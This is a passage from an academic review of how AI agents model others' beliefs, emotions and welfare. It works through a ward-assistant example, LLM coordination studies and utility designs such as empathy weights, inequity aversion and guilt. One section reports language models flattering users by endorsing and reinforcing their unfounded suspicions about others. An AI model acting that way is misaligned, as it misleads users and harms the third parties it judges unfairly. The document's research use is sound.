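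Theories that derive emotion from current beliefs and goals have the most difficulty with moods. In the logic of Steunebrink and colleagues, hope and fear both end as soon as the agent has carried out its plan. In the formula at the start of this section, Ana's fear drops to zero once she is certain she has the key. But she may still be tense ten minutes later and snap at R when it asks her to fill in a form.

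R could store her distress and let it fade. If it keeps 90% of its value each minute, about a third remains after ten minutes. The proposals from the previous section for a record of mental states with built-in inertia work in a similar way. A defender of the derived view can reply that the stored number is still a function of Ana's earlier beliefs and goals, so a program that remembered everything could recompute it. That seems correct for moods that began with an event R knows about. But if Ana is in a bad mood because she slept badly, and R doesn't know that, R has to infer her mood from how she behaves. A stored mood is therefore worth having for a program with limited memory and a partial view of people's lives, while immediate reactions to known events probably don't need a separate entry.

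People from different cultures may want different things, expect different things of each other, or use different words and facial expressions for the same appraisal. A model that derives emotions can handle differences in wants and expectations by changing the preferences and beliefs it assigns to people, as Houlihan and colleagues did for individual players. Differences in words and expressions affect the learned step from appraisals to emotion words. Their model learned this step from online observers who rated players of a single game show on English emotion words, so it may not transfer to other settings in places such as Osaka or Lagos. A separate emotion store has the same problem because it needs rules for what triggers each emotion and how people show it. Cultural differences are therefore a reason to collect new data, but they don't favor either approach.

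### An experiment that would separate the views

The derived view makes a testable prediction. If an observer knows everything relevant about a person's beliefs $B$ and goals $G$, then also knowing the emotion $e$ should not help to predict the action $a$:

$$\Pr(a\mid B,G,e)=\Pr(a\mid B,G).$$

Experimenters could test this with a version of the story of the present. They would give some participants a small gift and others a small annoyance, then ask what each participant believes about a stranger and how much they want to help. Finally, all participants would decide whether to give up a known amount of time or money to help the stranger. If, for example, the gift makes people more optimistic about the stranger's gratitude, and this fully explains why they help more, the result is consistent with the derived view, because the mood worked through a belief. If the gift still affects whether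 people help when their beliefs and goals are the same, emotion should have its own variable.

To test whether storing a mood helps a program, the experimenters could train three programs to predict the same people's choices. The first would receive beliefs and goals, the second would also receive a stored mood, and the third would receive a log of recent events of the same size instead of the mood. The third is needed because the "emotional" agent in Tileworld may have won only by remembering who had lied. The programs should then use their predictions to make their own decisions, such as whether to interrupt, since better predictions may not lead to better choices.

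As a complementary test, Chen and colleagues suggest changing someone's beliefs or desires directly instead of changing the situation. In the ward example, R's model might be edited so that Ana now knows where the key is but still wants it just as much. A program that represents beliefs explicitly can work out how her worry should change, but one that only learned which situations go with which emotions can't be tested this way because it has no belief to edit.

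The same approach would work for LLM agents that keep written records. Fei and Zhao's MENTIS has a field for emotions, but their main comparison removed all the mental fields together, so the drop in its score doesn't show how much the emotion field contributed. A more informative test would remove only that field and, in a separate run, fill it with another person's emotion. If the system's choices got worse with the wrong emotion but stayed the same without the field, the language model would be using the field when it is present and otherwise inferring the emotion from the rest of the record.

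## Whether modelling other agents improves decisions, and to what depth

An engineer could also delete everything R has recorded about Ana's mind. If R then interrupted her at the same moments as before, the record would have used computing time without improving anything. Deeper records use more computing time, because each further order multiplies the computation in both I-POMDPs and learned networks. TomAbd's gains in Hanabi came from first-order reasoning alone, so they don't show whether a second order would have helped further.

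### Answering questions and acting on the answers

A test can score how well a program answers questions about other agents' minds, which Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, or how well it acts among those agents, which they call functional theory of mind. The language models they tested predicted other agents well but still played badly. A program can also act well without being able to answer such questions. If R followed a fixed rule to tell whoever walked in about every key that had been moved, it would warn Ana without any record of what she believes.

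Deng (2026) reports in *CoSToM* that language models do well on standard theory-of-mind benchmarks but often fail in complex, specific tasks and depend heavily on prompts that lead them through the reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026), language models predicted what human players would do in simple games, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds. Unlike people, they could not apply what they had seen of a player to a second game. A version of R with this weakness would predict Ana no better after a month than on its first day.

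Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores how agents act when they arrange meetings and make deals for a user, which requires some idea of what the other side wants and what to keep from them. The models usually completed the task, but often accepted a poor meeting time or a poor deal. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but didn't solve the problem. However, a poor deal alone doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the other side or judged it correctly and gave in anyway.

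Most question sets also cover only a single moment. Cuzzolin identifies DynToM as an exception because this benchmark for language models tests whether a model can follow mental states as they change across connected scenes. Ana's afternoon would be a suitable test item: she is sure the key is in drawer 1, finds the drawer empty, suspects Ben of carelessness, and then learns that he moved the key because the drawer was broken. A model that reads only the last scene could report correctly that she is no longer annoyed, but not what changed her mind. DynToM still measures only understanding, so a perfect score would not show that R speaks up at the right moment.

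### What each further order adds

Experimenters can measure actions directly in simulations, because they set each agent's order of theory of mind and count its winnings. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) reports such simulations for four competitive games. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents of lower order, but third-order agents gained only a limited further advantage.

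Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors have both just played rock. A zero-order player, who has no theory of mind, expects rock again and plays paper. A first-order player expects that paper and plays scissors. A second-order player expects the scissors and plays rock. The first- and second-order players each beat the player one order below. A third-order player expects rock and plays paper, as the zero-order player does. With only three moves, extra depth soon leads back to a move that a simpler player would have made.

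That can't be the whole explanation, because returns also diminish in trading, where there are many more possible moves. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same three researchers found that first-order agents proposed better trades than agents without theory of mind. Second-order agents did better still, because they allowed for the competing offers others might make. The gains shrank above the second order.

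*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd and colleagues, 2017) found that second-order theory of mind helped a great deal in negotiations between agents that did not know each other's interests, while first-order theory of mind helped only a little. An offer reveals something about the person who makes it. If Ana asks Ben to take her Tuesday shift, he learns that she wants Tuesday off and may ask for more in return. To allow for this in her opening offer, Ana has to consider what Ben will conclude about her wishes, which requires second-order theory of mind. When people negotiated with the agents, they used second-order reasoning without prompting if the agent was capable of it.

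Deeper modelling is more useful in some environments than in others, as the title of the group's later paper states: *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022). On the ward, counting Ana's visits to each drawer is enough for R while her routine is stable, but not if the staff change every week and the key keeps moving.

Except for the experiment with people, these results come from programs built to the same design. They are good evidence that deeper modelling can improve decisions, but weaker evidence about how much R would gain from it with Ana, who may not reason about R at all.

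### One level too deep

In the example of rock, paper, scissors, the second-order player chooses rock because it expects a first-order opponent to choose scissors. It beats that opponent but loses to a zero-order player, who chooses paper.

The same mistake can spoil cooperation. Suppose R assumes that Ana expects it to know about moved keys and will therefore ask before opening anything. R waits for her question, but Ana is not thinking about R and walks straight to drawer 1. A first-order R, which considers only where she thinks the key is, would have warned her.

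Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, make the problem precise. An agent $i$ of order $k$ assumes that its partner $j$ has order $k-1$. In the situation $s$, it predicts the partner's action from that assumption and chooses its own action to go with it:

$$\hat a_j=\pi_j^{(k-1)}(s),\qquad \pi_i^{(k)}(s)=\arg\max_{a} Q(s,\hat a_j,a).$$

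$\pi$ is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and $Q$ is the value of the two actions together. A zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the environment.

In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B without communicating. Both earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Each agent sees only the other's last choice, and the game begins just after a failure, for example when both chose A. The zero-order agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B. The first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it keeps A. The second-order agent expects its partner to keep A, so it switches to B.

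Two zero-order agents therefore switch together in every round and never score. Two first-order agents each wait for the other to move, so they never score either. Over 15 rounds, both pairs earn 0 points, while two agents that tossed coins would average 37.5. A zero-order and a first-order agent earn the maximum of 75.

Mu and colleagues call two agents "aligned" when their orders differ by exactly one, since at least one of them is then right about the other. In this game, though, coordination depends on whether one agent's order is odd and the other's is even. A third-order agent would keep A, so it would coordinate perfectly with a zero-order partner even though it is wrong about how that partner thinks. The game is good evidence that a mistaken assumption about depth can ruin coordination, but it doesn't establish that partners need to be close in depth.

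### Matching depth to the partner

If R doesn't know how deeply its partner reasons, it can find out from the partner's behaviour. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that works as follows:

1. It predicts the partner's next action three times, assuming in turn that the partner has order 0, 1 and 2.
2. It selects one of these predictions, based on how accurate each assumption has been so far.
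3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It observes what the partner really does and records an error against every assumption that got it wrong.

They tried two rules for the second step. "Follow the leader" always uses the assumption with the fewest errors. "Hedge" picks an assumption at random, and each error an assumption makes multiplies its chance of being picked, relative to the others, by about 0.37.

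All agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Besides the choice between A and B, they were tested on two grid tasks and a kitchen task from the game Overcooked. On the grids, each agent has to reach its own goal without blocking the other. The second grid is so narrow that one agent has to step away from its goal to let the other pass. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The last three columns count steps, so lower is better, and a failure counts as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

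| Pair | A or B, points | First grid, steps | Second grid, steps | Kitchen, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 with order 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Order 1 with order 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Order 2 with order 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Order 0 with order 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Order 1 with order 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Follow the leader with order 0 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
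| Follow the leader with order 1 | 70 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 52.2 |
| Two follow the leader | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Two Hedge | 68.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

An adaptive agent paired with a first-order partner loses only one round of the A-or-B game while it finds out that its first assumption was wrong. Two agents that both use the follow-the-leader algorithm can fail completely, because they revise their assumptions in the same way at the same time. The Hedge algorithm avoids this because its random choices eventually make the two agents differ.

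These scores can be used to compare depths of modelling. Suppose half of R's partners have order 0, 30% have order 1 and 20% have order 2. In the A-or-B game, a first-order R scores 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and nothing with partners of order 1, for an average of 52.5. A second-order R averages 22.5, less than it would get by tossing a coin. An R that follows the leader averages 73.5. The second-order R does badly here because only 30% of partners have order 1. If most did, it would do better than a first-order R.

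The results with other kinds of partners are less impressive. Mu and colleagues added a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to the kitchen task, and averaged each agent's results over different partners. The two adaptive agents needed 48.1 and 49.2 steps, compared with 56.0 for the best fixed order and 49.1 for the trained agent, which has no explicit model of its partner. Adapting is clearly better than the wrong fixed depth, but in this kitchen it was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent mostly treated both added agents as zero-order partners.

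Mu and colleagues also chose a symmetrical kitchen and no communication, conditions in which mismatches do the most damage. When they added a third option, C, and made the model's choices more random, two first-order agents scored 54.3, while a first-order agent with a second-order partner scored only 46.5, even though the paper defines their orders as matching. Choosing at random would average 50. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. On the ward, R can often avoid the problem of mismatched orders by telling Ana what it is about to do.

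### When a section about other minds doesn't help

Many designers add theory of mind to an LLM agent by giving it a place to write down what it expects other agents to do. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether this improves a team's results.

Three agents each deliver a different resource (food, medicine or security) in a simulated city of four districts. One district holds the supplies. The other three start with a health of 100 and use up 10 units of each resource per turn. A district loses 5 points of health when a resource falls below 20 units and 10 points when it falls below 10. Each agent has up to seven turns, and on each turn it either moves to a neighbouring district or unloads supplies. The score is the average health of the three districts at the end, so it measures the results of the agents'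 actions.

Kostka and Chudziak compared four versions. In the basic one, agents only send messages and act. The second adds a private section for beliefs about the other agents. The third instead adds a private section for the agent's beliefs about the game. A program translates these beliefs into logic and checks them for contradictions. If it finds one, a language model explains it in words, and the agent has up to three attempts to revise its beliefs. The fourth version has both sections.

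The researchers ran all four versions on five models, none newer than 2024. GPT-4o scored high in every version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as high, so neither had much room to improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weakest but improved with both sections. Llama 3.1 8B did best with beliefs about others alone and got worse with the second section added. GPT-4o mini's results rose in some versions and fell in others. In several cases, adding a section made results more variable without reliably improving them. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then acted on the prediction, which is worse than making no prediction.

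Kostka and Chudziak attribute the losses to "cognitive load", meaning that a small model has too much to reason about at once. That is plausible but untested, and they ran no significance tests, so some of the differences may be chance. The task also required little theory of mind, because agents announced their plans in messages that the whole team could read. A medicine agent, for example, rarely had to infer where the food was going. The solver can find only contradictions. It would stop R from recording that the key is in both drawers, but it would accept the false belief "Ana knows the key is in drawer 2" because that belief is consistent.

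### Agreeing on a word without talking

A Schelling point is an option that people converge on without communicating, because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the other. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used this idea for a test that language models are unlikely to have met in training. Two copies of a model each receive an occupation and the same four words, in a random order, and win only if they choose the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

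| Condition | What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's occupation | stitches |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor knows the other's occupation | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's occupation | bicycle |

Both players also know who knows what. In the asymmetric game, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor has to give up "fabric" and even "stitches". The surgeon should expect this and choose "scalpel". R has the same problem as the tailor when it tidies up. Ana doesn't know that R has moved anything, so R has to leave the key where she will look first.

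Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in ten scenarios under all three conditions. They used three prompts, which asked for an answer only, for step-by-step reasoning, or for reasoning about what the other player knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, but had trouble in the zero-knowledge condition unless the prompt told it to reason about what the other player knew. The other 13 models were smaller: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight models from Google's open Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. In the asymmetric condition, they typically agreed on the expected word in 20 to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. In the zero-knowledge condition, most agreed on it in 10 to 30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost never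 with the others.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In the asymmetric condition, they most often misstated or ignored what the other player knew. In the zero-knowledge condition, they mostly chose the word that fitted their own occupation, which is the kind of egocentric error that Simulation Theory predicts. In many games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still failed to coordinate. These games are the study's clearest evidence that answering and acting are separate abilities.

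Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score deserves some caution because the same model wrote the scenarios, so its choice of a word that suits both a tailor and a surgeon probably matches the answer key better than another model's would. It also graded the reasoning. Every model played with a copy of itself, so two players could agree through a shared habit. The smaller models' failures are more informative because they occurred despite this advantage.

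### Inferring a motive from one side of the story

An assistant often has to judge people it knows only through a user's account, as when Ben complains to R that Ana snubbed him. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) describes a way to test such judgements against a known right answer. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive and let it interact with others, one of whom represents the user. The simulated user then tells the assistant under test what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The researchers can also make the simulated user more confident or more insecure, to see how a slanted account affects the result.

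*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a study that tested 12 language models and released a dataset of more than 20,000 samples. Models judged motives much more accurately when they could see the whole interaction than when they had only the user's account, and a biased account lowered their accuracy further. They sometimes endorsed and strengthened unfounded suspicions. They also needed more detail than people do to reach the right conclusion.

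How much Ben's complaint should change R's beliefs about Ana depends on R's model of Ben, and more reasoning about Ana can't replace that model. Suppose R thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Ana meant to snub Ben, and that Ben would call it a snub 90% of the time if it was one. If R assumes that Ben would misread an innocent silence only 10% of the time, his complaint raises the probability to 0.69. If R takes into account that Ben is insecure and would misread it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.27.

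More conversation doesn't necessarily help either. The assistant can ask questions, but according to 凤凰网 the models tended to stay consistent with what they had already written, which reinforced their first mistake. Repetition can also mislead a program that reasons with probabilities. If Ben repeats his complaint and R counts it as fresh evidence from a reliable witness, R's probability of a snub rises from 0.69 to 0.95, although R has learned nothing new.

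The test scores the inferred motive, not the advice based on it. An assistant could misjudge Ana and still make the harmless suggestion that Ben ask her what she meant.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Comparing a new model that has a theory-of-mind component with an old one that lacks it can't separate the component's effect from the model's. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, kept the model fixed and compared ways of improving it. Their games require players to work with teammates and infer hidden roles through conversation. Prompting and similar methods raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by only about 6 percentage points. Training on three games raised it from 33% to 81% in those games, against a much stronger opponent, and from 39% to 54% in three games it had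 not trained on. The gain in unfamiliar games suggests that the model learned skills that transfer between games. It doesn't establish that the model learned to represent other players' beliefs, because better persuasion or clearer messages would also raise the win rate.

An agent that reasons about its partner usually produces more text, and more reasoning of any kind can improve a decision, as majority voting did in Overcooked. A fair comparison therefore gives an agent that doesn't model its partner the same amount of computation to spend on the task. But extra computation can't explain every difference. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, two second-order agents reasoned more than a zero-order agent paired with a first-order one, but coordinated far worse.

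In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ferrara (2026) had language models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Minor changes to the format of a player's description or the framing of the instructions shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that had this effect in one frontier model shifted cooperation by only one point in another. An experiment that compares one theory-of-mind prompt with one plain prompt may therefore measure little more than the effect of phrasing, so each condition needs several wordings.

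*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) concludes that an agent can score highly with copies of itself and still coordinate poorly, just as it can have a high win rate in games of deception without deceiving anyone. The decisive test must pair the agent with partners it has not trained with, including people, and with partners that model others to different depths.

For R, such an experiment could use one language model in four conditions, all with the same amount of computation. R would reason only about the task, about Ana's beliefs, about what Ana believes R knows, or at whatever depth her behaviour suggests. A fifth condition would give R her actual beliefs and plans, to measure how much knowing them could help. The experimenters could get these by telling actors what to believe. The score would be the number of searches R prevents minus the number of times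 it interrupts, weighted as in the earlier calculation.

The people should include some who pay no attention to R and some who have learned to rely on its warnings. Those who rely on R take silence to mean that nothing has moved, so a late warning may harm them more. If reasoning about what people expect of R helped only with this group, a designer could start R with first-order reasoning and add second-order reasoning for someone who had begun to wait for its warnings.

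## How concern for other agents enters the decision

In the experiment just described, the experimenters decide how much a prevented search counts. On a real ward, R's program must contain a reason to spare Ana the search. A designer can supply that reason as a term in R's utility function, an emotion that R foresees, a response to how other people behave, or a rule that R follows regardless of what it calculates.

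### A weight on Ana's welfare

In the earlier calculation, silence cost Ana 6.6 on average and a warning cost her 2. Both losses were hers, so R would have made the same decision with any positive weight on her welfare. The size of the weight matters once helping her costs someone else something. Suppose the 2 is now R's own loss, because it has to break off another task, and R multiplies Ana's expected loss by a weight $w$. It speaks when

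$$w\times 6.6>2,\qquad\text{that is, when } w>\tfrac{2}{6.6}\approx 0.30.$$

This design is attractive because one number applies in every situation where R can estimate gains and losses, and an engineer can read and change that number.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, divide a fixed amount of concern between the agent and its partner:

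$$G(a)=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}(a)+\lambda\,G_{\text{other}}(a).$$

Here $G$ is the expected loss from action $a$. R would speak when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/8.6, or about 0.23, which is the same threshold on a different scale.

The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned 0. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had $\lambda=0$ never cooperated with each other. Agents with the same ability to predict and $\lambda=0.6$ both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, found a similar difference among learning agents that each had to keep their own internal state healthy. These agents helped a partner in distress only if the partner's state directly affected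 their own, and not if they could only observe the distress.

The Prisoner's Dilemma result follows almost directly from the payoffs. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $q$, it prefers to cooperate in a single round when

$$5\lambda>1+q.$$

With $\lambda=0$, no prediction can satisfy this inequality. Oddly, an agent needs a $\lambda$ of only 0.2 to cooperate with a partner it is certain will defect, but 0.4 if it is certain the partner will cooperate. This is because cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4 more, while cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3 more. At $\lambda=0.3$, the agent would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Planning further ahead can correct this. When Albarracin and colleagues paired such an agent with a partner that copied its previous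 move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised its cooperation from 47% to 95%.

### Caring how rewards are divided

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999:

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

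Here $N$ is the number of agents and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward. The $\alpha$ term penalises having less than others, roughly envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises having more, roughly guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with $\beta$ greater than 0.4 would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect for 5 points, but it would still defect against a defector. This behaviour is more sensible than what a fixed weight produces.

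In longer games, players earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Selfish learners failed, but when all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned regularly and the group did well. In Harvest, apples stop growing back where players pick too many. A single envious agent out of five was enough to prevent this, because it fined players who took too much. Each fine took 50 apples' worth of reward from its target, so the group kept its apples but lost a great deal of reward to fines.

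Envy can also make everyone worse off. In a two-player test, an envious agent pressed a button that removed apples from a richer player, although it gained none itself. An assistant with this preference could make Ana and Ben equal by letting Ana waste as much time as Ben had. The agents saw everyone's running totals directly, whereas R would have to estimate how well Ana is doing.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let agents differ in how they wanted rewards divided. Psychologists call this preference social value orientation and express it as an angle:

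$$\theta=\arctan\frac{\bar r_{\text{others}}}{r_i},\qquad U_i=r_i-w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta\rvert.$$

$\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the others' average reward and $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the agent's preferred angle. At 0° it wants everything for itself, at 45° an equal division, and at 90° everything for the others. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table gives a group's total reward and its equality, where 1 means that all agents earned the same:

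| Population | Harvest, total | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Each agent aimed to have the rewards go to others, but some agents had to receive them, and a few specialised in doing so.

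McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of mixed populations. The table supports this only weakly, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where the two can be compared directly, mixing made little difference relative to the variation between runs. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) later showed that mixed orientations produce varied behaviour in more kinds of game, and that learning to respond to this variety sometimes helps agents deal with unfamiliar partners.

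### Foreseeing guilt, blame and shame

An agent can also avoid harming others because it predicts that it would feel guilty. In Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, guilt depends on what the other agent was expecting. For R and Ana, the penalty would be

$$-\theta_g\,\max(0,\ \phi_{Ana}-r_{Ana}),$$

where $\phi_{Ana}$ is the reward R believes Ana expects, $r_{Ana}$ is what she gets, and $\theta_g$ is R's sensitivity to guilt. This suits an assistant that people rely on. Someone who counts on R's warnings expects more from it, so failing to warn them produces more guilt.

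Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who go after a stag together earn 40 each, and two who hunt hares earn 20 each. If they split up, the one hunting hares earns 30 and the other earns nothing, so players who distrust each other keep hunting hares. If players are sensitive enough to guilt, hunting the stag together becomes the only stable outcome. A sensitivity above 2 is enough if the partner expects at least 30, but it has to exceed 10 if the partner expects 22, and no level is enough if the partner expects 20 or less. In simulations, guilt-prone agents that kept track of their partner's expectations learned to cooperate from less promising starting points than those that did not.

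The dependence on expectations is also the main weakness, because people who have learned to expect little would get the least help. Suppose Ana has given up on the key and already expects to lose 10 on a wasted search. By this formula, R would feel no guilt about letting that happen.

Shaheed and Cunningham, in *Agents making moral decisions*, describe BDI agents that predict how each state in a plan will make themselves and the other agents feel, and choose plans accordingly. The emotions come from the OCC classification. What an agent cares about depends on its moral level, a simplified version of the stages into which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasoning:

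| Level | Emotions added at this level |
|---|---|
| 2 | its own joy and distress |
| 3 | feeling admired or reproached by others |
| 4 | pride and shame, from comparing its actions with a standard |

An agent has the emotions of its own level and all lower levels. To choose between two outcomes, it considers the emotions that occur in only one of them and bases its choice on those at the highest level. A level-4 agent will therefore accept distress to avoid shame.

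In their version of the three little pigs, any house brings joy, but a brick house takes unpleasant effort. Level-2 pigs build with straw or sticks, level-4 pigs build with brick, and level-3 pigs choose brick only if they believe another pig will judge them. Similarly, a level-3 R would warn Ana if it expected her to blame it for staying silent, and might say nothing if she would never find out that it knew.

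In a second story, the Pied Piper, the piper's decision depends heavily on his model of the villagers. They are at level 4 and would pay him for removing their rats. If he is at level 3 or 4 but believes they are at level 2, he makes the deal only when he can threaten to take their children. If he is at level 2 and believes they are at level 2 or 3, he makes no deal, even though they would have kept it.

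These agents predict other people's feelings but do not value them for their own sake. At level 2, others' feelings matter only if they lead to actions that affect the agent. At level 3 the agent wants approval, and at level 4 it wants to meet its standards. Shaheed and Cunningham planned to add pity and being happy for someone, which could lead agents to adopt other agents' goals. They had tested the design only in small scenarios with rules written for each story, so the results show how it works but not whether it produces good behaviour elsewhere.

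### Valuing those who value others

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, make an agent's concern depend on what it infers about the other. Their Bayesian Reciprocator has the utility function

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}\,R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to agent $j$ having the same utility function. On the ward, $B$ would take the place of $w$, and R would warn Ana if it was more than about 30% sure that she was a reciprocator too.

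R starts with a 50% probability that Ana is a reciprocator and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose Ana could instead be selfish or an unconditional altruist, each with a probability of 25%, and that people act by mistake about 1% of the time. If Ana refuses R an easy favour at their first meeting, the probability that she is a reciprocator falls to about 2%. If she refuses just after R has refused her one, it rises to about 66%, because a reciprocator would have refused as well. To tell these cases apart, R has to consider what Ana believes about R. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by having each agent work out what an onlooker would conclude from the events that both agents saw.

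In simulated evolution with populations of ten and games whose payoffs and options changed every time, reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, they outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes. When each pair met only once, reciprocators still did well if they could watch how others treated third parties, but selfish agents took over once about 7.5% of these observations were wrong. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocators tolerated two to three times as many mistakes as well-known simple strategies such as tit-for-tat.

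This is strong evidence that reciprocity based on inferred values can survive among selfish competitors, but the agent is a poor model for a ward assistant. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator", and its formula gives no weight to anyone it has firmly identified as having a different utility function. That includes unconditional altruists, so on a ward it would not help the kindest nurse or the rudest one.

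LASE, a learning algorithm from Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, has each agent give away part of its reward. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ the share

$$w_{ij}=\frac{Q_i(a)-\sum_{a_j'}\pi(a_j')\,Q_i(a_{-j},a_j')}{M},$$

or nothing if this is negative. $Q_i(a)$ is how good everyone's actions were for agent $i$. The sum is how good they would have been on average if $j$ had acted as $i$ predicted, and $M$ keeps the shares within bounds. Agents therefore reward others for being more helpful than expected.

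Two LASE agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a probability of about 0.93. In Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and the three others rewarded it with gifts, and the group's equality score was 0.80. Agents trained to maximise the group's total earned more, but their equality score was only 0.50. The gifts depend on what the recipient has done for the giver, so a patient who needs help and has nothing to offer would receive none, though Kong and colleagues describe the gifts as empathy.

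### Rules about how R may treat people

R could find out whether Ana knows about the move by reading her private messages. That might spare her both a search and an interruption, and the more weight R gives her welfare, the more attractive it becomes. A designer can rule it out in advance by restricting R's choice to a set $P$ of permitted actions:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in P}U(a).$$

The best argument for fixed rules is that they hold even when R's estimates are wrong. They also let Ana know what R will never do, even if she doesn't know its weights. But a rule still applies when breaking it would prevent a disaster, and someone has to think of each rule beforehand. Prohibitions alone also don't make R helpful, since it can obey them all by doing nothing. To make R helpful, the designer has to add a duty, such as telling people when something they are looking for has moved, and decide when that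 duty applies.

In Shaheed and Cunningham's work, an agent can know the standard "don't lie" and expect others to keep it, but only an agent at level 4 feels shame about breaking it. The standard influences which plan a level 4 agent chooses but doesn't rule any out, and agents at lower levels can ignore it.

### When people's interests conflict

Suppose Ana comes in while R is preparing a list that Ben and a third colleague, Carla, need. If R stops to warn Ana, Ben and Carla lose 4 each through the delay. If it finishes the list first, Ana has her expected loss of 6.6. Leaving R's own costs aside, the losses are:

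| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn Ana first | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Finish the list first | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

An R that adds up welfare finishes the list, and an R that protects the worst off warns Ana. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives the two rules as

$$W=\sum_i U_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=\min_i U_i,$$

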